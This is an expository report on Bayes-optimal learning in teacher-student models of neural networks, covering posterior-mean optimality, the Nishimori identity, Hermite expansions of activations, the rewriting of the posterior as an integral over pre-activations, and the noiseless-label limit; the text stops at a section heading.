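# Bayes-optimal inference in teacher-student models of neural networks: the statistical-physics approach and its limits

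## What is a teacher-student model, and what does optimal learning mean in it?

A teacher-student model is a mathematical setup for studying how much a neural network can learn from a given number of examples. A neural network here is a function that passes weighted sums of its inputs through simple nonlinear functions. One network, the teacher, has random weights and labels a set of random inputs. A second network of the same form, the student, receives the inputs and labels but not the weights, and must predict the teacher's output on new inputs. Because the theorist chooses every probability distribution in the problem, the smallest error that any student could reach has a definite value. For real data, nobody knows that value. In *Understanding Machine Learning via Exactly Solvable Statistical Physics Models*, Zdeborová (2021) asks how many of the 50,000 samples in the image collection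 Cifar10 a learner needs, and whether architectures or algorithms are responsible if current methods need more.

The teacher-student model comes from the physics of the perceptron, a network without hidden units whose output is the sign of one weighted sum. In 2019 conference slides, Krzakala traces the model to Carnevali and Patarnello (1987), to Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989), and to Gardner and Derrida (1989), in *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks*. For a perceptron with weights of +1 or −1, calculations from that period predicted a sudden jump to perfect learning at about 1.25 examples per weight. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated training as a random process with a temperature and included rules that the student's architecture cannot represent. Schwarze and others then analyzed the committee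 machine, a two-layer network whose output is the majority vote of a few hidden units. Nearly all of this work relied on the replica method, a non-rigorous way to average a logarithm over random data. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the replica results for the perceptron and related models in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*.

### The two-layer model

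Most of the recent work concerns a teacher with one layer of $k$ hidden units. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates its output is

$$f_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The vector $w_i$ holds the weights of hidden unit $i$, $v_i$ is its readout weight, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear activation function, and $\theta$ denotes all the weights. The argument of $\sigma$ is the unit's pre-activation. The inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the weights have mean square 1, so dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps each pre-activation of order 1 as $d$ grows. The factor $1/\sqrt k$ keeps the output of order 1 as $k$ grows when the units' contributions vary in sign.

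The teacher's weights $\theta^0$ come from a known distribution $P(\theta)$, the prior. The training set $\mathcal D$ consists of $n$ inputs $x_\mu$ with labels $y_\mu=f_{\theta^0}(x_\mu)+\sqrt{\Delta}\,z_\mu$, where $z_\mu$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\Delta$ is therefore the noise variance. The likelihood is the probability density of the labels if the weights were $\theta$. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior to give the posterior, the distribution of the teacher's weights given the data:

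$$P(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{P(\theta)}{Z(\mathcal D)}\prod_{\mu=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\Delta}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_\mu-f_\theta(x_\mu))^2}{2\Delta}\right).$$

The constant $Z(\mathcal D)$ makes the total probability 1. Weights that miss the labels by much more than the noise lose probability exponentially fast.

All this assumes the matched setting, in which the student knows the architecture, the prior and the noise level, and lacks only the weights. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues point out in *The committee machine* (2018) that in practice nobody knows the teacher's model. This report returns to students with wrong assumptions when it discusses how reliable the formulas are. Many calculations also give the student the readout weights. When $k$ grows in proportion to $d$ and $n$ in proportion to $d^2$, this does not change the leading-order results, because the $k$ readout weights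 carry negligible information compared with the $kd$ hidden weights.

### Why the posterior mean is optimal

Write $\hat f(x)=\langle f_\theta(x)\rangle$ for the posterior mean, the output averaged over the posterior. Let $g$ be any other prediction computed from the data and the new input $x$. Adding and subtracting $\hat f(x)$ inside the square gives

$$\mathbb E\big[(f_{\theta^0}(x)-g)^2\mid\mathcal D,x\big]=\mathbb E\big[(f_{\theta^0}(x)-\hat f(x))^2\mid\mathcal D,x\big]+(\hat f(x)-g)^2 .$$

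The cross term is $2(\hat f(x)-g)$ times the conditional average of $f_{\theta^0}(x)-\hat f(x)$. That average is zero because, given the data, the teacher follows the posterior, and $\hat f(x)$ is by definition the posterior's average output. So any other $g$ has a larger expected squared error, by its squared distance from $\hat f(x)$. The error of $\hat f(x)$ itself is the posterior variance of the output, and its average over datasets and new inputs is the Bayes-optimal error $\varepsilon$. This error measures how much the outputs of the networks that are still plausible after training differ from one another.

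The inequality holds for any method of computing $g$ from $\mathcal D$ and $x$, including gradient descent, kernel regression and training a much larger network. Random initialisation does not help, since the random seed carries no information about the teacher. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with $d=150$ and $k=75$, in which a regression on fixed random features had a higher error than the Bayesian network, despite using roughly three times as many features as the network has parameters. The bound ignores computing time, however, so a method may fall short of it because the posterior mean takes too long to compute.

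Papers differ on whether the error includes label noise. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, measure error against the teacher's noiseless output, as we do here. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues measure it against a new noisy label, which adds $\Delta$ to every error value.

The optimal student averages outputs, not weights. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues note that plugging the averaged weights into the network gives a larger square error. In a network with hidden units, averaging the weights can discard everything the student has learned. This happens when $\sigma=\tanh$, the student has to learn the readout weights, and the priors are symmetric about zero. Reversing the signs of $w_i$ and $v_i$ together then leaves the function unchanged, so the posterior gives both versions the same probability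 and every weight averages to zero. A network with these averaged weights outputs zero for every input.

The bound concerns the average error over teachers drawn from the prior, so another method can do better on a particular teacher. For example, a program that ignores the data and always returns the same function has zero error if the teacher happens to be that function. A less contrived example has a single weight $w$ with a standard Gaussian prior and one observation $y=w+z$, where the noise $z$ has variance 1. The posterior mean is $y/2$, and its error for a given $w$ is $(1+w^2)/4$, which averages to $1/2$ over the prior. The raw estimate $y$ has error 1 for every $w$, but it is still better than the posterior mean when $w^2>3$, which happens about one time in twelve. In large networks these fluctuations should shrink, so that nearly every teacher drawn from the prior gives nearly the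 same error, but the guarantee still does not cover a teacher that is untypical of the prior.

### The teacher as one more posterior sample

Let $\theta^1,\dots,\theta^s$ be independent samples from the posterior. The Nishimori identity states that, for any bounded function $g$,

$$\mathbb E\,\big\langle g(\mathcal D,\theta^0,\theta^2,\dots,\theta^s)\big\rangle=\mathbb E\,\big\langle g(\mathcal D,\theta^1,\theta^2,\dots,\theta^s)\big\rangle .$$

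*Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (2019) proves this in a few lines. We can generate a teacher and its data by drawing the teacher first and then the data, or by drawing the data from its overall distribution and then the teacher from the posterior. Both methods give the same joint distribution. In the second, $\theta^0$ is drawn from the posterior just as $\theta^1$ is, independently of the other samples once the data are fixed. Exchanging $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ therefore changes no average. Someone given the data and a shuffled list of $\theta^0,\theta^1,\dots,\theta^s$ could only guess which entry was the teacher.

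The name comes from the theory of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025) recounts that the identities first appeared there, on a special line of the phase diagram where physicists can compute the main quantities exactly. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) explains a consequence for learning: the overlap between student and teacher (the normalised inner product of their weight vectors) has the same distribution as the overlap between two students sampled from the posterior. We can therefore use the overlap between students to estimate how close they are to the teacher without knowing the teacher's weights.

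The identity also provides an imperfect check on simulations. Barbier and colleagues ran pairs of independent Monte Carlo chains, which are random walks designed to eventually sample the posterior. They compared the squared difference between the two students' outputs with the squared difference between a student's output and the teacher's. The two eventually agreed, as they should, but they also agreed when the chains were stuck in a metastable state away from the true posterior. Passing this test therefore does not prove that a simulation has reached the optimum.

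The price of using one sample instead of the full average follows at once. Fix the data and a new input, and let $V$ be the posterior variance of the output. The teacher's output and the sample's output are independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is $V+V=2V$. The posterior mean has expected squared error $V$. Averaging over datasets and inputs, a single posterior sample has error $2\varepsilon$, known as the Gibbs error. An average over $s$ independent samples has variance $V/s$, and its error is

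$$\varepsilon_s=\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{s}=\frac{s+1}{s}\,\varepsilon .$$

With two samples, the excess falls from 100 to 50 per cent; with ten, it falls to 10 per cent, and with a hundred, to 1 per cent. Successive states of one Monte Carlo chain resemble each other, so in practice the gain per sample is smaller. The factor of 2 applies to the clean error, which excludes label noise; if both errors include $\Delta$, the ratio is less than 2. Barbier and colleagues estimated the optimal clean error by halving that of sampled networks.

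The factor of 2 is specific to square error. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 without noise, and a fraction $p$ of the posterior favours +1 on some input. A single sample disagrees with the teacher with probability $2p(1-p)$, while a majority vote over the posterior errs with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. The first probability is between 1 and 2 times the second, depending on how divided the posterior is. This agrees with *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026), where the ensemble of perceptrons misclassifies fewer inputs than a typical member, but the ratio of their error rates is not fixed.

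### Free entropy and information

The constant $Z(\mathcal D)$ looks like bookkeeping, but most of the theory consists in computing its logarithm. It is the probability density of the observed labels given the inputs, averaged over every teacher in the prior. The free entropy is the average logarithm per example,

$$f_n=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\ln Z(\mathcal D).$$

Physicists call $Z$ a partition function, and the free entropy is a free energy with the sign reversed. (Some papers divide by $d$ instead of $n$.) Since $Z$ is the density of the labels, $-nf_n$ is their entropy given the inputs. Part of that entropy is only noise, $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\Delta)$ per label. The rest is the mutual information between teacher and data, the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about the weights:

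$$\frac{I(\theta^0;\mathcal D)}{n}=-f_n-\frac12\ln(2\pi e\Delta).$$

A short argument connects this to the error. Before the student sees the label of a new input, its uncertainty about that label has variance $V+\Delta$, of which $\Delta$ is noise. A Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given variance, so one further example adds at most

$$\frac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}\right)$$

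to the mutual information. If the error equals the noise variance, for instance, the next example is worth at most half a bit. The bound becomes an equality when the student's uncertainty about the output is Gaussian and $V$ hardly varies from input to input, both of which the large-network theory assumes. The growth of the total free entropy with $n$ then determines the Bayes-optimal error, and nobody has to construct the posterior mean itself.

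### Hermite coefficients and the regimes of size

How many examples a student needs depends on the activation function, and the useful description of $\sigma$ splits it into polynomial parts that are uncorrelated under Gaussian input. The Hermite polynomials begin with $\mathrm{He}_0=1$, $\mathrm{He}_1=z$, $\mathrm{He}_2=z^2-1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3=z^3-3z$. The Hermite coefficients of $\sigma$ are the averages $\mu_\ell=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z)]$ over a standard Gaussian $z$, and

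$$\sigma(z)=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{\mu_\ell}{\ell!}\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z),\qquad \mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}.$$

Barbier and colleagues list the values for two common activation functions, ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero) and a steep hyperbolic tangent.

| Activation | $\mu_0$ | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | $\mu_3$ | $\mu_4$ | $\mu_5$ | Mean square |
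|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU$(z)$ | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.399 | 0 | −0.399 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\tanh(2z)$ | 0 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.614 | 0 | 1.563 | 0.635 |

The linear part accounts for about 73 per cent of the variance of ReLU, the quadratic part for another 23 per cent, and higher terms for only the remaining 3 per cent or so. For $\tanh(2z)$, the linear part accounts for 84 per cent. The function is odd, so it has no quadratic part, and the remaining 16 per cent is cubic or higher.

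Applying the same expansion to the network shows what there is to learn at each order. The linear part of the teacher depends on the hidden weights only through the vector $\sum_i v_iw_i$, which has $d$ entries. The quadratic part depends on them only through the symmetric matrix $\sum_i v_iw_iw_i^{\top}$, which has about $d^2/2$ entries. A general cubic part would have about $d^3/6$ entries, far too many to determine individually from $d^2$ examples. With that much data, a student can learn the cubic and higher parts only by recovering the teacher's $k$ weight vectors, which have $kd$ entries in all.

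Exact results exist in several regimes, all of which let $d$ grow without limit but differ in how $k$ and $n$ grow with it. In the oldest, the setting of the committee machine, $k$ stays fixed and $n$ is proportional to $d$, so the numbers of examples and weights are comparable. If $k$ is also proportional to $d$ while $n$ stays proportional to $d$, the weights far outnumber the examples, and learning reduces to linear regression. If $k$ is proportional to $d$ and $n$ to $d^2$, the numbers of examples and weights are again comparable, but the teacher is a much richer function than in the fixed-width case. Nguyen and Barbier place this wide network between the fixed-width case and networks with $k$ much larger than $d$, whose hidden weights hardly change during training.

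Results for the wide cases are recent. In 2021 Zdeborová listed as an open problem the two-layer network whose hidden units, outputs and examples all grow in proportion to the input dimension, noting that no formula was known, even a heuristic one. In 2025 Barbier, Camilli and colleagues gave a heuristic formula for a single output and $n$ proportional to $d^2$, covering general activation functions. They argue that this regime matters in practice because developers of large language models also scale parameters and training data proportionally. The similarity is limited to this scaling, since their teacher has random weights and, in the basic model, its inputs have no structure.

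## How does the posterior mean become an integral over hidden pre-activations?

With the readout weights fixed and known, the posterior mean at a test input $x_0$ is a ratio of two integrals over the hidden weights:

$$\hat f(x_0)=\frac{\int dW\,P(W)\,f_W(x_0)\,L(W)}{\int dW\,P(W)\,L(W)}.$$

Here $W$ stands for the $k$ vectors $w_1,\dots,w_k$, and $L(W)$ is the likelihood of the training labels without its constant factor, which cancels. Each integral has $kd$ dimensions, or 78,400 for a network with 100 hidden units and 784-pixel input images.

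Apart from the prior factor, the integrand depends on the weights only through the pre-activations $h_{i\mu}=w_i\cdot x_\mu/\sqrt d$ on the training inputs and $h_{i0}=w_i\cdot x_0/\sqrt d$ on the test input. If $w_i$ changes in a direction orthogonal to all of these inputs, neither the likelihood nor the prediction changes. To compute the posterior mean, it is therefore enough to know the distribution of the pre-activations under the prior.

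### Replacing the weights

Take a single hidden unit, drop its index, and suppose that its weights are independent standard Gaussians. For each training input, insert a factor of 1 in the form $\int dh_\mu\,\delta(h_\mu-w\cdot x_\mu/\sqrt d)$. The delta function is zero unless $h_\mu$ equals the pre-activation, so $h_\mu$ can replace $w\cdot x_\mu/\sqrt d$ everywhere else in the integrand. The weights then remain only in the prior and inside the delta functions, and the density of $h=(h_1,\dots,h_n)$ is

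$$p(h)=\int dw\,P(w)\prod_{\mu=1}^{n}\delta\!\left(h_\mu-\frac{w\cdot x_\mu}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Next, write each delta function as a Fourier integral, $\delta(u)=\int\frac{d\hat h}{2\pi}\,e^{\mathrm i\hat h u}$, where $\mathrm i$ is the imaginary unit. The weights now appear only in an exponent, and only linearly. Each coordinate $w_j$ has the coefficient $-\mathrm i a_j$, with $a_j=\sum_\mu\hat h_\mu x_{\mu j}/\sqrt d$. The average of $e^{-\mathrm i a_jw_j}$ over a standard Gaussian is $e^{-a_j^2/2}$, and the $a_j^2$ sum to $\sum_{\mu\nu}\hat h_\mu\hat h_\nu\,x_\mu\cdot x_\nu/d$. This leaves

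$$p(h)=\int\frac{d\hat h}{(2\pi)^n}\,\exp\!\Big(\mathrm i\,\hat h^\top h-\tfrac12\hat h^\top C\hat h\Big),\qquad C_{\mu\nu}=\frac{x_\mu\cdot x_\nu}{d}.$$

The matrix $C$ is the Gram matrix of the training inputs. If it has an inverse, the last integral is an ordinary Gaussian one:

$$p(h)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^n\det C}}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12h^\top C^{-1}h\Big)=\mathcal N(h;0,C).$$

So a unit's pre-activations on the $n$ inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance $C$. Since the prior draws each unit's weights independently, the vectors $h_1,\dots,h_k$ of different units are independent too. For Gaussian weights, there is a shorter derivation, because weighted sums of Gaussians are jointly Gaussian and the covariance of $h_\mu$ and $h_\nu$ is $x_\mu\cdot x_\nu/d$. The longer derivation also works for non-Gaussian weights and shows what happens when $C$ has no inverse.

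These steps are exact. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any fixed set of inputs with an invertible $C$, however the labels were generated, although the posterior mean is guaranteed to be optimal only in the matched setting. The integral now has $kn$ dimensions instead of $kd$, which is fewer whenever $n<d$. For 100 hidden units and 100 images of 784 pixels, the number of dimensions falls from 78,400 to 10,000.

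*A Correspondence Between Random Neural Networks and Statistical Field Theory* (Schoenholz, Pennington and Sohl-Dickstein, 2017) derives this form for networks of any depth, with the training loss included. It notes a similarity to the replica method, in which integrating out the random couplings of a spin glass makes copies of the system interact. Here, integrating out the weights makes different inputs interact through $C$. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) uses the same change of variables to work out which hidden units respond to which classes after training. Pre-activations suit that question because they directly give each unit's response to each image.

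The units are independent only under the prior. Each label depends on the sum of all the units' contributions, so the likelihood couples them. This coupling makes the remaining integral hard because the posterior does not split into $k$ separate problems.

### Removing the test input

The test input adds one more pre-activation per unit, and it can be integrated out. Let $c$ be the vector with entries $c_\mu=x_\mu\cdot x_0/d$, and let $c_0=x_0\cdot x_0/d$. Applying the derivation above to all $n+1$ inputs gives a Gaussian whose covariance is $C$ bordered by $c$ and $c_0$. The standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian then gives

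$$h_0\mid h\;\sim\;\mathcal N(m,s^2),\qquad m=c^\top C^{-1}h,\qquad s^2=c_0-c^\top C^{-1}c.$$

This also holds under the posterior. The labels depend only on the training pre-activations, so the likelihood multiplies the joint density of $h$ and $h_0$ by a function of $h$ alone, and the distribution of $h_0$ given $h$ does not change.

The test input $x_0$ is the sum of a linear combination of the training inputs, which determines $m$, and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder's contribution depends only on the component of the weight vector orthogonal to the training inputs. The training pre-activations don't constrain that component, so the contribution is still random, with variance $s^2$. For example, let $d=4$, with training inputs $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,1,-1)$ and test input $(1,1,-1,1)$. Then $C$ has ones on its diagonal and $1/2$ elsewhere, $c=(1/2,0)$ and $c_0=1$. The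 formulas give $m=(2h_1-h_2)/3$ and $s^2=2/3$.

The prediction needs the average activation of each unit rather than its average pre-activation. Define

$$\bar\sigma(h)=\int dg\,\frac{e^{-g^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\sigma(m+sg).$$

For common activation functions this integral has a closed form. van Meegen and Sompolinsky give it for ReLU and for a sigmoid based on the error function. With $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, the ReLU formula is

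$$\bar\sigma(h)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-m^2/2s^2}+m\,\Phi(m/s).$$

If $h_1=1$ and $h_2=2$ in the example, then $m=0$. Applying ReLU to this mean gives zero, but the correct average is about 0.33.

The posterior mean is now an average over training pre-activations alone:

$$\hat f(x_0)=\frac{\int\prod_i dh_i\,\mathcal N(h_i;0,C)\;\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_i v_i\,\bar\sigma(h_i)\;L(h)}{\int\prod_i dh_i\,\mathcal N(h_i;0,C)\;L(h)}.$$

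Here $L(h)$ is the same likelihood as before, with each network output written as $\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_iv_i\sigma(h_{i\mu})$. The test input appears only in $\bar\sigma$, so we can use the same posterior samples of $h$ for every test input, recomputing $c$ and $c_0$ each time. If $x_0$ is orthogonal to every training input, $\bar\sigma$ does not depend on $h$, and the prediction is the same as before training.

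The same conditioning splits the posterior variance $V$ of the output, whose average is the Bayes-optimal error, into two parts:

$$V=\mathrm{Var}\!\Big[\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_iv_i\,\bar\sigma(h_i)\Big]+\Big\langle\frac1k\sum_iv_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\sigma(h_{i0})\mid h_i\big]\Big\rangle.$$

The first part is uncertainty about the training pre-activations, and the second comes from the component of $x_0$ outside the span of the training inputs. For a linear activation and readout weights with mean square 1, the second part equals $s^2$, whatever the labels are. With random Gaussian inputs and $n\le d$, $s^2$ averages $1-n/d$, because $n$ training inputs span $n$ of the $d$ directions.

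### More examples than input dimensions

When $n$ exceeds $d$, the Gram matrix is singular. It is an $n\times n$ table built from vectors with only $d$ coordinates, so its rank is at most $d$, and the formula with $C^{-1}$ no longer makes sense. The Fourier integral still does. Assume the inputs span all $d$ dimensions, and let $u_1,\dots,u_{n-d}$ be orthonormal vectors with $Cu_a=0$. Along these directions the quadratic term $\hat h^\top C\hat h$ vanishes, and integrating the remaining exponential produces a delta function:

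$$p(h)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12h^\top C^{+}h\Big)\prod_{a=1}^{n-d}\delta(u_a\cdot h).$$

The matrix $C^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $C$ on the directions where it is non-zero and gives zero on the rest. The delta functions appear because $d$ weights cannot produce $n$ arbitrary pre-activations. They confine each unit's $h$ to a $d$-dimensional subspace, so the integral effectively has $k\min(n,d)$ dimensions. The test pre-activation then equals $c^\top C^+h$ with no remaining variance, because $x_0$ is a combination of the training inputs.

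van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested this case by projecting images at random onto 50 dimensions and training on 100 of them. Their theory, with the pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse, matched the simulations closely. Schoenholz and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming layers much wider than the number of examples. That is more than the formula needs, since it only requires an invertible covariance.

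When $n$ grows as $d^2$, the change of variables does not reduce the dimension of the integral. A network with $d=150$ and $k=75$ has 11,250 hidden weights. With $n=d^2$, it has about 1.7 million training pre-activations, and the delta functions leave only 11,250 of those dimensions free. Large-network calculations in this regime use the same Fourier steps but average over the random inputs instead of the weights.

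### Weights that are not Gaussian

Only one step used the Gaussian prior: the average of $e^{-\mathrm i a_jw_j}$. For another distribution with independent weights, replace $e^{-a_j^2/2}$ by that distribution's own average, $\chi(a_j)=\mathbb E\,e^{-\mathrm i a_jw_j}$. For weights of $+1$ or $-1$ this is $\cos a_j$, and

$$p(h)=\int\frac{d\hat h}{(2\pi)^n}\,e^{\mathrm i\hat h^\top h}\prod_{j=1}^{d}\cos\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_\mu\hat h_\mu x_{\mu j}\Big).$$

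This is still exact, and the covariance is still $C$, but the integral over $\hat h$ is no longer standard. The density consists of up to $2^d$ isolated spikes, one for each value of $h$ that some choice of signs produces, so the change of variables only relabels a sum over sign patterns.

In a large network, one pre-activation is a sum of many small terms, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian even for binary weights. But the calculation needs the joint distribution of $n$ pre-activations, which need not be Gaussian, because together they can determine the weights exactly. For example, with $d=2$, binary weights and the single training input $(1,\tfrac12)$, the four possible sign patterns give four different values of $h_1$, so $h_1$ determines both weights and every test pre-activation. For the test input $(0,1)$, the Gaussian formula gives a conditional variance of 0.4,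 but the true value is 0.

Some changes to the prior affect only $C$. If a unit's weights are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then $C_{\mu\nu}$ becomes $x_\mu^\top\Sigma x_\nu/d$. A Gaussian bias in each unit adds its variance to every entry of $C$, which can raise the rank of $C$ by one.

### Integrating out the readout weights

If the student must also learn the readout weights and their prior is Gaussian with variance 1, they too can be integrated out exactly. For fixed pre-activations, the network's outputs are weighted sums of the $v_i$, so they are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is

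$$K_{\mu\nu}(h)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(h_{i\mu})\,\sigma(h_{i\nu}),$$

often called the kernel. The normalising constant of the posterior becomes

$$Z(\mathcal D)=\int\prod_{i=1}^{k}dh_i\,\mathcal N(h_i;0,C)\;\mathcal N\big(y;0,K(h)+\Delta I\big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The prediction follows from the usual formula for Gaussian regression, averaged over the posterior of $h$:

$$\hat f(x_0)=\Big\langle\kappa(h)^\top\big(K(h)+\Delta I\big)^{-1}y\Big\rangle,\qquad\kappa_\mu(h)=\frac1k\sum_i\bar\sigma(h_i)\,\sigma(h_{i\mu}).$$

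This removes $k$ more dimensions, but evaluating the integrand now requires solving a system of $n$ linear equations. Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, interpret the formula as an exact mixture. Under the prior, the outputs of a finite network are a mixture of Gaussians with different kernels, and training gives more weight to the kernels that make the observed labels likely.

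One can go further and use the outputs themselves as variables, which leaves only $n$ dimensions. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, do this with a delta function that sets a whole function equal to the network's output. The posterior is then the likelihood times the prior density of functions. That density has no simple formula at finite width, so they expand it in powers of one over the width. Using pre-activations requires more variables, but their prior density has an explicit formula.

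Their paper also connects the integral to training. Gradient descent on the full dataset, with weight decay and added Gaussian noise, samples the Bayesian posterior if the learning rate is tiny and the run is long enough. The network's output averaged over training time then equals the posterior mean. This assumes that training explores the posterior properly, which they support with numerical evidence rather than a proof. They found that outputs decorrelated from their earlier values considerably faster than weights did. This is plausible, since many changes to the weights leave the outputs almost unchanged.

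### Several hidden layers

The same steps work in a deeper network, one layer at a time. Suppose there are $L$ hidden layers of width $k$, and each layer above the first forms its pre-activations as $h_i^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_jW_{ij}^{(\ell)}\sigma(h_j^{(\ell-1)})$ with standard Gaussian weights. For fixed activations in layer $\ell-1$, those activations play the role of inputs. The pre-activations in layer $\ell$ are therefore Gaussian and independent across units, and their covariance is the kernel of the layer below:

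$$p(h^{(1)},\dots,h^{(L)})=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal N\big(h_i^{(1)};0,C\big)\;\prod_{\ell=2}^{L}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal N\big(h_i^{(\ell)};0,K^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

Fischer and colleagues write out the derivation in full. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) call the same construction an exact rewriting and use it to estimate how many examples a network needs to learn a given target.

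Every factor is Gaussian, but the joint distribution is not, because the matrix $K^{(\ell-1)}$ depends on the pre-activations below it. Its determinant therefore varies and has to stay in the integral. Each layer above the first has $k^2$ weights and $kn$ training pre-activations, so integrating over pre-activations reduces the number of dimensions only if $n<k$. With more examples than units, $K^{(\ell-1)}$ is singular, and delta functions again constrain the pre-activations of the next layer.

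Given the training pre-activations in every layer, the test pre-activations follow their prior distribution, so we can draw them from the bottom layer upwards with the conditional Gaussian formula. In each layer, $C$, $c$ and $c_0$ come from the kernel of the layer below. We can average out the top layer's test pre-activations as in the two-layer model, but those in lower layers affect the mean and variance of the test pre-activations above them, so their integrals generally remain.

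### Where approximation begins

All the formulas so far hold at finite size. Theorists introduce approximations when they evaluate the integrals, so papers that start from the same exact expression can differ in accuracy.

The simplest approximation replaces each random kernel by its average, which separates the layers. Schoenholz and colleagues tested it on random networks with 100 layers of 500 tanh units and found that it correctly predicted the typical size of the pre-activations but not their fluctuations from network to network. Fischer and colleagues show that the variance of the kernel's entries shrinks as one over the width, which justifies the approximation when the width grows and $n$ stays fixed. When $n$ grows in proportion to the width, an unusual kernel is exponentially unlikely under the prior, but it can also increase the likelihood by an exponentially large factor, so the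 posterior may favour it.

Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, integrate out the readout weights of a two-layer network exactly and then approximate the integral over pre-activations. They use a generalised central limit theorem to treat a weighted sum of each unit's $n$ activations as Gaussian, and conjecture that this approximation becomes exact when $n$ and $k$ grow in proportion.

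van Meegen and Sompolinsky use a saddle-point approximation, which evaluates an integral at the point that dominates it. In their version, the hidden units become independent even after training, which is not true of the exact posterior. The usual justification requires a fixed number of integration variables, but here the number grows with $n$. As a check, they solved the linear network by a second method, integrating out one layer at a time. They found that the saddle-point equation for the readout weights lacked a term proportional to $n/k$. The term is negligible in their setting because they reduce the prior variance of the readout weights as $n$ grows, but they conclude that the approximation is not valid in general.

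## How do exact labels reduce the dimension of the integral?

If the labels carry no noise, only pre-activations that reproduce every label exactly contribute to the posterior mean. Letting $\Delta$ go to zero turns the Gaussian likelihood of each label into a delta function:

$$L(h)=\prod_{\mu=1}^{n}\delta\big(y_\mu-f(h_{1\mu},\dots,h_{k\mu})\big),\qquad f(h_1,\dots,h_k)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i\,\sigma(h_i).$$

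Each label imposes one equation on the $k$ pre-activations of its own input, and one equation normally removes one dimension. For $n\le d$, the integral therefore shrinks from $kn$ to $(k-1)n$ dimensions. For $n>d$, where each unit's pre-activations already lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, $kd-n$ dimensions remain, as long as that number is positive. The reduction is small in a wide network. With 100 hidden units and 100 inputs, the integral drops from 10,000 dimensions to 9,900. With one or two hidden units, the reduction can be enough to make the problem solvable by hand.

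### The Jacobian factor

A delta function of $f$ has unit area when $f$ is the variable of integration, but here the integral is over the pre-activations. With a single label, the points where $f$ lies between $y$ and $y+\epsilon$ form a thin layer of thickness $\epsilon/|\nabla f|$. The layer is thicker, and holds more probability, where $f$ changes slowly.

The co-area formula extends this to several equations at once. Diaconis, Holmes and Shahshahani (2012), in *Sampling From A Manifold*, use it to write down conditional distributions on curved surfaces. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of pre-activations that match all the labels, and let $dA$ be its surface area. Then

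$$\int dh\,g(h)\prod_{\mu}\delta\big(y_\mu-f(h_\mu)\big)=\int_{\mathcal S}\frac{g(h)}{J(h)}\,dA(h).$$

The Jacobian $J$ is the square root of the determinant of the table of inner products between the gradients of the $n$ equations. For $n\le d$, each equation involves the pre-activations of a different input, so the gradients are orthogonal and $J$ is a product:

$$J(h)=\prod_{\mu=1}^{n}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i^2\,\sigma'(h_{i\mu})^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

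The factor $1/J$ affects the posterior. For example, with $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, one training input with label 2, and independent standard Gaussian pre-activations, the points that match the label form a segment and two half-lines. The segment runs from $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$, and both units are active on it. On each half-line, one pre-activation equals 2 and the other is negative. The gradient of $f$ has length $J=\sqrt2$ on the segment and $J=1$ on the half-lines. Integrating the Gaussian density divided by $J$ gives 0.087 for the segment and 0.054 for the two half-lines combined, so the posterior probability that both units are active is 0.62, whereas leaving out $J$ would give 0.70.

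van Meegen and Sompolinsky describe the same limit for the weights: among networks that fit the data exactly, the prior alone determines the posterior probability. This is true in the sense that the likelihood no longer distinguishes between these networks. If we measure the set of solutions by its surface area, however, the factor $1/J$ remains and favours regions where the outputs are insensitive to the weights.

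### Why the limit of vanishing noise

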